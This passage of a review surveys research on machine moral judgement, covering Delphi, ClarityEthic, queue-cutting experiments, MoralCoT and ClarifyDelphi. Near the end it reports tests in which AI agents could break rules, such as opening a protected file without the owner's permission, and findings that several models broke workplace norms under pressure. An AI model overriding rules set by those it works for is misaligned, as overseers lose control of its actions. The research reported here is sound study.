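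One set of edits changed the norm but kept the story and the correct label. For example, a norm that it is rude to insult people out of anger might become one that it is important to tell others when they have angered you. With 180 misleading norms, accuracy fell only to 98.3%, so the classifier was barely using the norm.

Another set changed a few words of each story in a way that should reverse the label. In one, a child who had given classmates cigarettes gave them candy cigarettes instead, so the norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applied. Accuracy on these 188 stories fell to 51.6%. This means the classifier responded to about half the edits rather than guessing, since one that ignored them all would have scored close to zero. It did worst when the edit changed an object, as in the cigarette example, getting only 26% of 23 cases right.

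The classifier was also easy to mislead. When Fitzgerald inserted a false judgement into the text, such as a claim that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space, accuracy fell to 77%. Subtler hints reduced it to 59%.

Fitzgerald concludes that norms may matter more for training a model than for its later judgements. ClarityEthic's results fit this idea, but the contrast set is weak support for it because the classifier also saw the consequences. Emelin and colleagues found that consequences alone are enough for 98% to 99% accuracy, so the norm can add almost nothing. The same classifier might also miss an edit to the action if the original consequence still matched the old label. A much better test would be to swap the norms given to a classifier that sees only the action and the norm. Fitzgerald also wrote the edits and chose the new labels alone, and some of those labels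 may be debatable.

### How people rated the norms

For the published version, 15 graduate students rated the plausibility and relevance of norms from several systems on a scale from 1 to 3. Plausibility was how convincing a norm was as an assessment of the action, and relevance was how closely it related to the human-written norm for the same story. One question concerned a man slurping spaghetti with his mouth open. "It's rude to eat loudly around others" would presumably score well on both measures, while "It's rude to hog a table" would not.

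| System | Plausibility | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 1.73 | 1.79 |
| BART-large, fine-tuned | 2.28 | 1.95 |
| ChatGPT | 2.45 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 2.08 |
| ClarityCoT with ChatGPT | 2.55 | 2.11 |
| ClarityEthic | 2.42 | 2.28 |

ClarityEthic ranked first for relevance but below the general language models for plausibility. It led in relevance partly because it was trained on norms from the same dataset as those used for comparison. In the first version, neither difference from ChatGPT was statistically significant.

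The raters often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.295 for the plausibility of ClarityEthic's norms and 0.169 for their relevance. Sun and colleagues say kappa is misleadingly low here because more than half of the answers fell in one category. But raw agreement on relevance was 46%, which is low for a question with three options.

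The two versions also describe the raters differently: as Asian graduate students who each judged 10 actions in the first, and as people from English-speaking countries who each judged 20 in the published version. Yet the scores that appear in both versions are identical, except that ClarityEthic's relevance score rises from 2.18 to 2.28. It is therefore unclear whose opinions the ratings record, which matters because norms may vary between cultures.

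### Value Kaleidoscope and listing more than two considerations

Many dilemmas involve more than one consideration on each side. Value Kaleidoscope, which Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024, lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an action and assesses whether each one supports or opposes it. For the woman who witnessed a crime, the list might include her safety, the victim's right to justice and a duty to protect others. ClarityEthic would give only one norm for each side. Sun and colleagues argue that ClarityEthic is more general because it doesn't depend on a value system chosen in advance.

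In the ClarityEthic tests, Value Kaleidoscope had an accuracy of 0.605 on Moral Stories but a macro-F1 of 0.750. With equal numbers of actions to support and oppose, macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy if every action gets one of the two labels. The system probably gave no clear verdict on some actions, and these counted as errors in the accuracy but not in the macro-F1. The figures would fit a system that gave a verdict on about four-fifths of the actions and was right on three-quarters of those.

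The low accuracy may therefore reflect the difficulty of turning a list of values into one label more than the quality of the list. Declining to choose a side might be the best answer in a contested case, but it can't be scored as correct on Moral Stories, where every action has exactly one correct label.

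## Delphi and its hybrid with written moral rules

Delphi learns norms during training but doesn't state them when it judges a situation. It takes a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a label and a few words, such as "it's bad". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the system. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) added a hybrid that grounds an event in written moral rules before judging it. The hybrid includes Delphi, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the grounding adds.

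Delphi can respond to context without naming a norm. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested this ability on 259 situations made by adding details to simple ones. Delphi judged 88.7% correctly, while the best result from GPT-3, a general language model, was 75.4%. Delphi can only use the details it receives, whereas a later system, ClarifyDelphi, asks about missing ones.

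### The Norm Bank

About 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements come from Social Chemistry 101, and 144,000 come from Moral Stories. The rest come from ETHICS and from Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts that people checked for offensive or prejudiced meanings. The researchers also trained Delphi to compare two actions, using pairs from Scruples, but left that task out of their main results.

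The number of separate human judgements is much smaller than 1.7 million. Social Chemistry 101 has 292,000 rules of thumb, so each one appears about five times on average, in different forms. The researchers combined actions with their situations, turned statements into questions, and varied the grammar and punctuation. They also reversed the judgements in many rules, so that Delphi would learn to agree that protecting other people's feelings is kind and disagree that doing so is rude. These agree-or-disagree statements account for 478,000 items.

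Each of the other 1.2 million items describes a situation and has a positive, negative or discretionary label. Discretionary is the neutral label, for conduct that is up to the individual. The items also have short text answers, which can be more specific, such as "it is rude".

Some of these judgements have little to do with morality. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi classifies drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, which is a matter of health. Jiang and colleagues defend their broad selection by citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That argument supports including table manners but not medical advice.

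### What the 92.8% measures

On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's judgements agreed with those of annotators 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching, but the comparison is less clear than it looks.

The 92.8% is the average of two human ratings that Jiang and colleagues list separately in the earlier paper. Crowd workers accepted 91.2% of Delphi's text answers about situations and 94.3% of its yes-or-no answers. Its accuracy on the three labels was lower, at 80.4%, compared with 40.6% for always choosing the most common label. Accuracy rises to 93.5% when good and merely permissible conduct count as one label, so about two-thirds of the label errors confuse those two.

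GPT-4 also had no examples to work from, while Delphi had trained on a huge number of similar items. Examples seem to matter a lot here. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without any and 82.8% with 30 in its prompt, though the first score comes from automatic label matching and the second from human ratings. A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data (fewer than 2,000 items). Pre-training probably gave the models much of what they needed, leaving them mainly to learn how these annotators answer. GPT-4 is also several generations old now, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

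### Learning from cases, and Rawls's procedure

Jiang and colleagues give two arguments for working bottom-up. The practical one is that machines have difficulty applying abstract rules to real situations, where the rules often conflict. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, for example, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people you love. Early artificial intelligence systems relied on hand-written rules and failed on varied real-world input, whereas modern systems learn from examples.

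Jiang and colleagues also argue that a bottom-up method leaves less room for the researchers' own values, because collecting many people's judgements of familiar cases involves fewer decisions about which principles to consider than writing rules does. They admit that they could not avoid value-laden choices entirely. Including Social Bias Frames to counteract prejudice was one such choice, and a good one, but it meant that their own values helped shape Delphi.

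The Delphi paper traces the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" that would present many moral cases to many people and look for the principles behind their judgements. Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent people, meaning those who were informed, reasonable and sympathetic. The Norm Bank applies no comparable test to its crowd workers, so it resembles Rawls's procedure more in form than in the quality of its evidence.

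By 1971, Rawls had concluded that principles should sometimes give way to firm judgements about cases, and that widely held judgements should sometimes give way to principles of justice. Philosophers call the result, in which principles and judgements fit together, *reflective equilibrium*. Delphi covers only the judgements. The hybrid adds principles but still falls some way short of what Rawls described, because a conflict in one case never leads it to revise a rule or retrain Delphi.

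### How the hybrid grounds an event

Delphi's mistakes gave the researchers a practical reason to add rules. It judged practising the drums to be acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It also judged genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs", apparently because creating jobs is usually good. Jiang and colleagues note that nothing in a system of this kind forces its answers to be consistent.

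The hybrid first splits an event into parts, using grammatical cues such as conjunctions and prepositions. For example, it splits "shooting a bear to save your child" into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 then writes paraphrases of the event, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". The system uses natural language inference to check that each paraphrase and the original entail each other, and discards any paraphrase that fails this check or tests of length and sentence structure. Delphi judges the original event, the remaining paraphrases and the parts.

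Next, the hybrid uses COMET, the model of everyday knowledge described earlier, to infer what the event involves. COMET generates five inferences for each of 11 kinds of relation, such as what the person wanted and how others would see them. In the bear example, it infers that the person is brave, needed a gun and wanted to protect themselves. The hybrid counts morally relevant terms in these inferences and applies written rules to the counts. For example, if protecting consciousness features more strongly than killing, one rule returns "neutral", because saving a life may justify the killing.

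The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set out the moral system that most thoughtful people already use. His ten rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom or pleasure, deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep promises, obey the law and do their duty. Jiang and colleagues chose them as a demonstration and don't claim they are correct. The researchers programmed some rules in more than one way, so a single rule can contribute several judgements.

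The hybrid now has a collection of judgements, each labelled positive, neutral or negative. It arranges them in a *moral constraint graph*, in which every judgement is a point and a line joins any two that conflict. Two judgements conflict if, for instance, they apply the same moral concept but have different labels.

### Solving the bear example

The hybrid decides which judgements to trust by solving a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values can meet every constraint in a list. If no choice can, MaxSAT gives each constraint a weight and looks for the choice that minimises the total weight of the violated constraints.

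In the hybrid, $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps judgement *i* and 0 if it drops it. Each judgement has a weight $w_i$, and *E* is the set of conflicting pairs. The hybrid maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

and every variable is 0 or 1. The first sum is the weight of the judgements it keeps. In the second sum, $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the hybrid drops at least one judgement from a conflicting pair, so each conflict it resolves earns one point. Delphi's judgements of the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other judgements have a weight of 1. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well on development data.

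The labels and weights for the bear example are as follows.

| Source | Judgement | Label | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | Shooting a bear to save your child | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi | Defending your child by shooting a bear | Neutral | 3 |
| Delphi | Shooting a bear | Negative | 1 |
| Delphi | Save your child | Positive | 1 |
| Rule | Killing, version 1 | Negative | 1 |
| Rule | Killing, version 2 | Neutral | 1 |
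| Rule | Causing pain | Neutral | 1 |
| Rule | Obeying the law | Neutral | 1 |
| Rule | Overall moral valence | Neutral | 1 |

Delphi labels the event and its paraphrase differently, although they mean the same thing. This example assumes seven conflicts. The negative judgement of the original event conflicts with all five neutral judgements, and version 1 of the killing rule conflicts with version 2 and with the neutral paraphrase. Shooting a bear can be bad while saving a child is good, so those two judgements are compatible.

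| Choice | Weight kept | Conflicts resolved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Drop all five neutral judgements | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Drop the judgement of the original event | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Drop that judgement and version 1 of the killing rule | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The last choice is the best of all 512 possible choices. It leaves five neutral judgements, one negative and one positive. The hybrid then takes a majority vote, so its verdict is neutral, the same verdict Jiang and colleagues report.

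The objective allows some contradictions to remain. If the original event conflicted only with its paraphrase, dropping either judgement would lose three points and gain one, so the hybrid would keep both. Dropping a judgement with a weight of 3 is clearly worthwhile only if it conflicts with at least four others that the system keeps. In the bear example, the solver identifies the judgements that don't fit but doesn't change the verdict, since a simple vote among all nine judgements would also have come out neutral, by five to three to one.

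### What the rules gain and what they cost

Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on difficult, morally charged queries from Delphi's public demonstration. Five annotators judged each query, and the majority answer counted as correct. The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on these adversarial queries but 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank.

The researchers describe the loss as minimal, but Delphi alone makes few errors on the Norm Bank. If its error rate on the sample was close to its overall rate of about 7%, two extra percentage points amount to over a quarter more errors. The hybrid would make fewer mistakes in total only if adversarial cases made up more than about 35% of what people asked. But wrongly accepting genocide is much worse than misjudging somebody's manners, so the trade could still be a good one for a system that the public can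 query freely.

The adversarial test also favours the hybrid somewhat, because the researchers chose topics on which Delphi did poorly. A different system could look better on those topics just by making different mistakes. The hybrid also paraphrases, splits events and applies rules, so part of the gain might come from asking Delphi the same question in several ways rather than from Gert's rules.

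### The graph as an explanation

The hybrid's graph is a stronger explanation than the attention weights in the 2022 norm-supported model. Unlike an attention weight, each judgement in the graph is labelled with the side it favours. The hybrid's final vote also uses only these judgements, so it can't be based on the story alone.

This makes an erasure test straightforward. In the worked example, deleting the four neutral rule judgements and solving the problem again changes the verdict to negative, which shows that they affected the outcome. A shaded list of norms cannot show this. A user who disagrees with a rule can also remove it or change its weight.

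The graph is faithful only about this last stage. It shows that Delphi, a neural network with 11 billion parameters, labelled "shooting a bear" as negative, but not why. The rule judgements depend on word counts in COMET's inferences, which may be wrong or incomplete. In the example, the rule against causing pain returns "neutral", although shooting a bear presumably hurts it. Perhaps the pain counts as justified under the rule, or COMET's inferences didn't include pain. Either way, the judgement counts as a full vote for "neutral".

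The number of votes also depends partly on how the rules are programmed. Programming the killing rule in a third way would add another vote without adding another moral consideration. A reader might mistake five neutral judgements for five independent reasons.

Ties are another problem. If the hybrid had rejected the paraphrase in the worked example, 11 choices would have tied for the best total. Three lead to a neutral verdict, seven to a negative verdict and one to a tied vote. The graph would look like an orderly resolution of the conflict whichever choice the solver returned.

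### Whether averaged opinion can serve as ethics

Talat and colleagues object that Delphi treats moral questions like a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed an ox's weight and the average guess was very close to the true figure. They argue that moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check, and that the majority can be badly wrong. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe.

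Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes opinion without endorsing it, as the World Values Survey does when it reports moral views from many countries. They take no position on whether objective moral truths exist. They suggest that if such truths exist, averaging many judgements might approach them, just as averaging guesses gets close to the number of marbles in a jar. If there are none, the judgements can still be raw material for a morality that people construct.

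The marble jar example makes the same point as the ox example and has the same weakness. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove a prejudice that most annotators share. Jiang and colleagues accept this elsewhere, as their reason for wanting top-down principles.

Delphi's training data resembles a survey more than its answers do. A survey reports how many people gave each answer and who they were, whereas Delphi gives a single judgement, often about a situation that nobody has been asked about.

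Jiang and colleagues oppose using Delphi to make decisions for people, but they use it to control other software. In one experiment, a language model wrote five possible continuations at each step of a story, and Delphi's scores determined which to keep. Human raters found these stories more caring and more beneficial to the characters than stories written without Delphi. This may be useful, but Delphi is then enforcing the opinions it learned, like the chatbot filter discussed earlier.

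Jiang and colleagues respond to the earlier objection that a guide to conduct cannot contradict itself. They argue that only the finished principles have to be consistent, and that reflective equilibrium is meant to reconcile judgements that start out in conflict. This is a good defence of collecting diverse judgements but a weaker one of acting on Delphi's answers, because, as they acknowledge, Delphi doesn't reconcile conflicts in this way.

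Talat and colleagues' remaining objection is about accountability. Moral views change through debate, so people need to be able to challenge a judgement and know who is responsible for it. The crowd workers could defend their own answers, but they cannot control how Delphi uses them. The hybrid helps a little, because a user can identify the judgement or rule to dispute.

### Annotators and other cultures' customs

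Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Norm Bank mostly reflects the views of educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Talat and colleagues criticise an earlier claim that the data represented diverse views "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". Combining several datasets doesn't make the annotators more diverse if all the datasets drew on similar people.

Delphi's answers about customs abroad are uneven. It calls greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, and both answers fit local custom. But it also accepts the greeting in Qatar, which Jiang and colleagues count as an error, and it calls eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. The correct answers probably come more from the underlying language model's pretraining text than from the annotators.

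In their defence, Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between societies' moral systems. This supports some optimism about widely shared prohibitions, such as the one on murder, but is less relevant to manners and family obligations, which make up much of the Norm Bank and vary more from place to place. Gert's rules wouldn't correct the mistake about eating with the left hand either, since none of them covers table manners. Jiang and colleagues agree that future systems need data from many more cultures.

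### The human-rights test

To measure prejudice in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everybody has every right in the declaration, so they counted any output that disagreed with a statement as bias. Delphi's outputs disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105.

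They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank plus 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race and other identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The table gives the percentage of errors for some of the groups.

| Type of identity | Delphi | Delphi+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
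| All types | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07 | 2.02 |
| Continent of origin | 2.96 | 2.30 |
| Country of origin | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Religion | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 |

Delphi's error rate was low overall but much higher for statements about poor, homeless, rich and other economic groups. Some of the disagreements may not be prejudice, however. "People from North Korea have the right to..." can be a claim about what the law there allows, which may be false. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", Delphi's error rate fell to 0.19%. They interpret this as a sign that Delphi had learned to distinguish how the world is from how people want it to be. With the new wording, it still denied some rights to homeless people and people from North Korea.

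The test may also miss much of Delphi's prejudice. Delphi made no errors about gender on it, but visitors to the demonstration soon got sexist and racist answers, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. A formal statement about equal rights makes the expected answer more obvious than an ordinary question does. The website added a disclaimer within days of the launch, and soon afterwards it required visitors to accept terms of use before asking anything.

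Delphi+ halved the errors without losing accuracy on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues present it as a step towards top-down correction, but only their choice of topics was top-down. The corrected answers still came from crowd workers, so this method can remove a prejudice only if most of them don't share it.

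## Judging when a norm may be broken

Everybody at a deli knows the rule against cutting in line, so a system that judges a queue only has to decide whether somebody has a good enough reason to break it. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested Delphi on 66 questions about queues, half of which described exceptions that most people would allow. Delphi scored the same as a program that always answers no.

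### When people accept cutting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues wrote 25 scenarios about someone who wants to skip a queue. Twelve take place at a deli, seven outside a bathroom and six at airport security. At the deli, one customer has dropped a soup spoon and needs another, one is a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich. The researchers recruited 407 people online, kept the 301 who passed an attention check, and assigned each person to one location.

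Participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable in each scenario. They also rated how much better or worse off cutting would leave the person doing it, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They then judged what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut, which psychologists call *universalization*, and finally how likely the scenario was on any given day.

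Approval of cutting in line varied by degree, which doesn't fit a simple ban. Jin and colleagues report that 76 of 86 people would let the diabetic customer go first, but only four of 86 would do the same for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours. A slightly subtler rule would let people cut unless they want the main service, such as buying food at the deli. That rule would allow cutting to get a spoon, but it would not allow the diabetic customer to cut, because that customer also wants to buy something.

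The rule's purpose may explain more. Jin and colleagues suggest that a queue exists to share out a service in an efficient and orderly way, treating everyone's claim as equal. A customer who has already waited and received the wrong order can return to the front without defeating that purpose. Awad and colleagues tested purpose only roughly, by recording whether the person wanted the main service and whether they had already waited. Their final model did not include whether the person had already waited.

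Universalization correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The burden on other people in the queue also predicted them, but the benefit to the person cutting did not. This is odd, because the diabetic customer's need seems to be the whole reason for letting them through. Perhaps need affects the verdicts through universalization. A queue still works if every customer in a medical emergency goes first, but not if every hungry customer does.

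These are correlations between answers from the same people, so some participants may have decided on a verdict first and then chosen ratings to match. Asking for the ratings before the verdicts made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had weighed the consequences before giving a verdict, but the result would look the same if people had decided first and used the ratings to justify their decision.

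### How SEP-nets combine a rule with deliberation

Psychologists often distinguish fast thinking, which applies a ready-made rule, from slow thinking, which works through the details of a case. Awad and colleagues propose that people use fast thinking to follow rules and slow thinking to decide when to override them. Slow thinking here includes weighing consequences and asking what everyone could agree to.

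They represent this with a *SEP-net*, short for scenario, evaluation and preference network. It extends the conditional preference network, or CP-net, a diagram of how one preference depends on other facts. A CP-net could record that John never lets anyone cut at the airport but does elsewhere, provided that he is not running late. A SEP-net has three layers:

| Layer | Content in the queue study | What it can depend on |
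| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | The location and the reason for cutting | Nothing else in the network |
| Evaluation | The seven ratings | The scenario and other evaluations |
| Preference | Whether cutting is acceptable | Anything in the network |

An arrow directly from the scenario to the preference represents fast thinking, as when someone refuses simply because the queue is at an airport. Slow thinking is represented by the path that runs from the scenario through the evaluations to the preference.

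The researchers used statistical tests to decide which arrows to draw. Verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, so they drew an arrow from location to preference. But each location had its own set of reasons for cutting in line, so the difference may come from those reasons rather than from a special rule about airports.

The simpler of two versions, SEP-Table, learns by counting. It divides the answers to each rating question into four bands, from lowest to highest. For a given location and reason, it then finds the most common verdict among training participants whose rating fell in the same band:

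$$v_i = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\; N(y \mid \text{location}, \text{reason}, q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the band for rating *i*, *y* is "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and *N* is the number of participants who gave that verdict. Each of a participant's seven ratings, except the benefit to the person cutting, contributes a vote $v_i$. The model predicts the verdict with the most votes and breaks ties with the most common verdict for the location. The second version, SEP-SVM, replaces the counts with support vector machines, a standard method for separating two classes.

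In a later paper, also called *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compared both versions with standard methods. They trained each model on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five times.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 73.3 | 0.02 seconds |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 78.7% | 73.1 | 0.11 seconds |
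| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 72.2 | 0.26 seconds |
| Random forest (decision trees built separately) | 76.5% | 71.2 | 0.30 seconds |
| VORACE (a group of neural networks) | 71.7% | 66.2 | 182 seconds |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 64.9 | 6.2 seconds |

SEP-Table matches XGBoost on accuracy, and its small lead on F1 is well within the variation between the five tests. Its advantage is that a person can inspect its tables to see which ratings voted for the verdict. Those votes determine the verdict, so the explanation is faithful to the model's calculation.

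It is much less useful for judging new cases. The network needs a person's own ratings before it can predict that person's verdict, so a human has already done most of the slow thinking. It also needs training answers for each reason, so the test can't have included unfamiliar ones. The researchers don't report how accurate a program would be if it gave the most common verdict for each scenario, so it is unclear how much the ratings add. Location, the fast route, does little in SEP-Table except break ties. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence for the theory of fast and slow moral thinking.

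### MoralCoT and the purpose of the rule

A language model can at least attempt the evaluation itself. Jin and colleagues devised MoralCoT, the prompting method later used as a baseline for ClarityEthic. It prompts a model with a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the action would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt. The last question is whether, given all this, it is OK to break the rule.

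They tested it on MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 questions with verdicts from human participants. Of these, 66 concern queues, 54 concern damage to a neighbour's property, and 28 concern a summer camp's ban on jumping into a pool. The underlying model was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The F1 scores below weight each label by how common it is, unlike macro-F1.

| System | F1, queues | F1, all questions | Accuracy, all questions |
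| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no" | 33.3 | 46.0 | 60.8% |
| Random answers | 44.9 | 49.4 | 48.8% |
| Delphi | 33.3 | 48.5 | 61.3% |
| Delphi++, trained on extra public queries | 36.6 | 58.3 | 62.2% |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 42.4 | 53.9 | 64.4% |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 62.1 | 64.5 | 66.1% |

The gain on queues is large, but overall accuracy rose by less than two points. MoralCoT mainly changed the kind of mistake the model made. When asked directly, InstructGPT almost always applied the rule, and 98.5% of its errors were refusals to allow an exception. With MoralCoT that share fell to 67%, because the model allowed more exceptions, including some that people would reject.

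It also became worse at predicting how people's answers would split. Its cross-entropy against the human answers rose from 1.59 to 3.20, so it was often confident in a verdict that many people didn't share.

The model may not have followed the reasoning that MoralCoT was meant to produce. When Jin and colleagues checked its answers to the separate questions, it did no better than random guessing on whether an action fitted the rule's purpose (an F1 of 36.6, against 41.5 for random answers), but it did better than random on the harm an action would cause (55.0 against 35.2). The improvement may therefore come more from reasoning about costs and benefits than from reasoning about the purpose of a queue.

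Similar wording also seems to have influenced InstructGPT's verdicts. On questions about the bathroom queue, the similarity of two descriptions correlated at 0.90 with the similarity of the model's answers. Someone who needs to clean the bathroom and someone who needs to use it have very different claims to go first, but their descriptions are nearly the same.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test, which used new cases to compare o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The first 130 cases were based on the story about a neighbour's property. The main test had 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule, for instance by opening a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of them, breaking the rule would do little harm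 and benefit everyone involved, while in the other half it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker.

All four models were nearly perfect on the cases where the rule should stand. On the exceptions, they did badly when told to apply simple rules, reasonably well when asked for a bare yes or no, and nearly perfectly when told to simulate a negotiation between everyone affected. In a queue, simulating the negotiation would mean working out whether the people waiting would agree to let the diabetic customer through.

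However, Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, and the negotiation prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit. The near-perfect score shows that the models could apply this standard, but it isn't evidence that they would match human verdicts on a real queue.

Another prompt told the models to apply a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were higher. The models mostly chose the intended method, so they used less computation than when they simulated a negotiation every time. This is closer to switching between fast and slow thinking than anything in the fitted SEP-net.

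### ClarifyDelphi and the missing fact

"Someone cut in line at the deli" doesn't contain enough information for a good verdict. For such descriptions, the ClarifyDelphi system (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) outputs Delphi's initial judgement and tries to ask the question whose answer could change that judgement most.

The question writer first learned from questions that crowd workers had written, five for each of 6,425 situations. It then improved by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes outputs with a high reward more likely. To calculate the reward, a second model invents two answers to each question, one that would strengthen the initial judgement and one that would weaken it. The system adds each answer to the situation, and Delphi gives the probabilities that the result is bad, OK or good. The reward is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of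 probabilities:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2 \frac{q_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{p_j + q_j}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that don't overlap at all.

Suppose the question is "Why did they cut in line?" (the numbers here are invented). If the answer is a medical emergency, Delphi gives probabilities of 0.1 for bad, 0.8 for OK and 0.1 for good. If the answer is impatience, it gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.54. For "What day was it?", two different answers might give 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0.7, 0.3, 0, a divergence of 0.01, so training would favour the first question.

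Pyatkin and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 500 situations, then try to think of two answers to a question about each one, one that would support their judgement and one that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 34% for the same model's questions before reinforcement learning. For a method that always asked a "why" question, the figure was 37%. This simple method's strong result fits the queue study, where the reason for cutting in line mattered a lot.

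Another system in the comparison wrote many questions and picked the one with the highest divergence. Its invented answers reversed Delphi's judgement 33% of the time, against 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. Some details seem to change Delphi's judgement without mattering much to people, so optimising too strongly for the reward can make the questions worse.

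ClarifyDelphi generates a question that identifies a possible gap for the user to fill, whereas a model can output the "more information needed" label in Scruples without identifying what is missing. However, ClarifyDelphi cannot detect when it has enough information, so it generates a question for every situation. One possible remedy would be to generate a question only when the expected divergence is high. Pyatkin and colleagues limited conversations to three questions because later ones become repetitive. They evaluated the questions but not whether the answers improved Delphi's verdicts.

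### GAIN and the pressure to break workplace norms

A deli cashier with a strict policy against queue-jumping can refuse a customer who asks to go first, make an exception or call the manager. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, gave people and language models these same kinds of choice in 1,200 business scenarios. Each scenario has a business goal and a norm that may conflict with it. In one, a large customer threatens to leave unless the company builds a special feature that company policy forbids.

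The researchers used a language model to help write 200 basic scenarios about hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. They then made five more versions of each by adding a pressure to break the norm. The pressure could be a benefit to the business, a risk in following the norm, an appeal to loyalty or sympathy, an instruction from a superior, or a personal reward such as a bonus.

Seven crowd workers responded to each scenario. Without added pressure, they followed the norm 71.8% of the time, broke it 10.9% of the time, and otherwise referred the decision to a superior. Under pressure, they followed it 42% to 52% of the time. An instruction from a superior had the largest effect, raising the share of violations to 33.4%. A personal reward raised it to 20.1%.

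Without pressure, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss followed the norm about as often as people did. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke it in 68% to 76% of cases, while GPT-4.1-mini referred 79.8% of decisions to a superior. Under pressure, GPT-5 seldom broke the norm on its own and referred 54% to 72% of decisions to a superior.

The models differed most clearly from people in how they responded to personal rewards. With a bonus at stake, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the norm in at most 4% of cases. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training after the initial language learning discourages self-serving behaviour. This difference from people is probably an advantage. The queue participants gave no weight to how much the person cutting would benefit, but workers imagining their own bonus were almost twice as likely to break a norm. People may judge exceptions more strictly when somebody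 else would gain from them.

Agreement between the workers was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kawarada and colleagues see this as a sign of real dilemmas, so they don't mark any answer as correct. They compare a model's mix of choices with the workers' mix using 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a score of 1 means the two are identical. In finance, GPT-4.1 scored 0.95 without pressure but 0.68 when a superior had asked for an exception. A high score doesn't guarantee agreement on particular cases, because a model can break norms as often as people do but in different scenarios.

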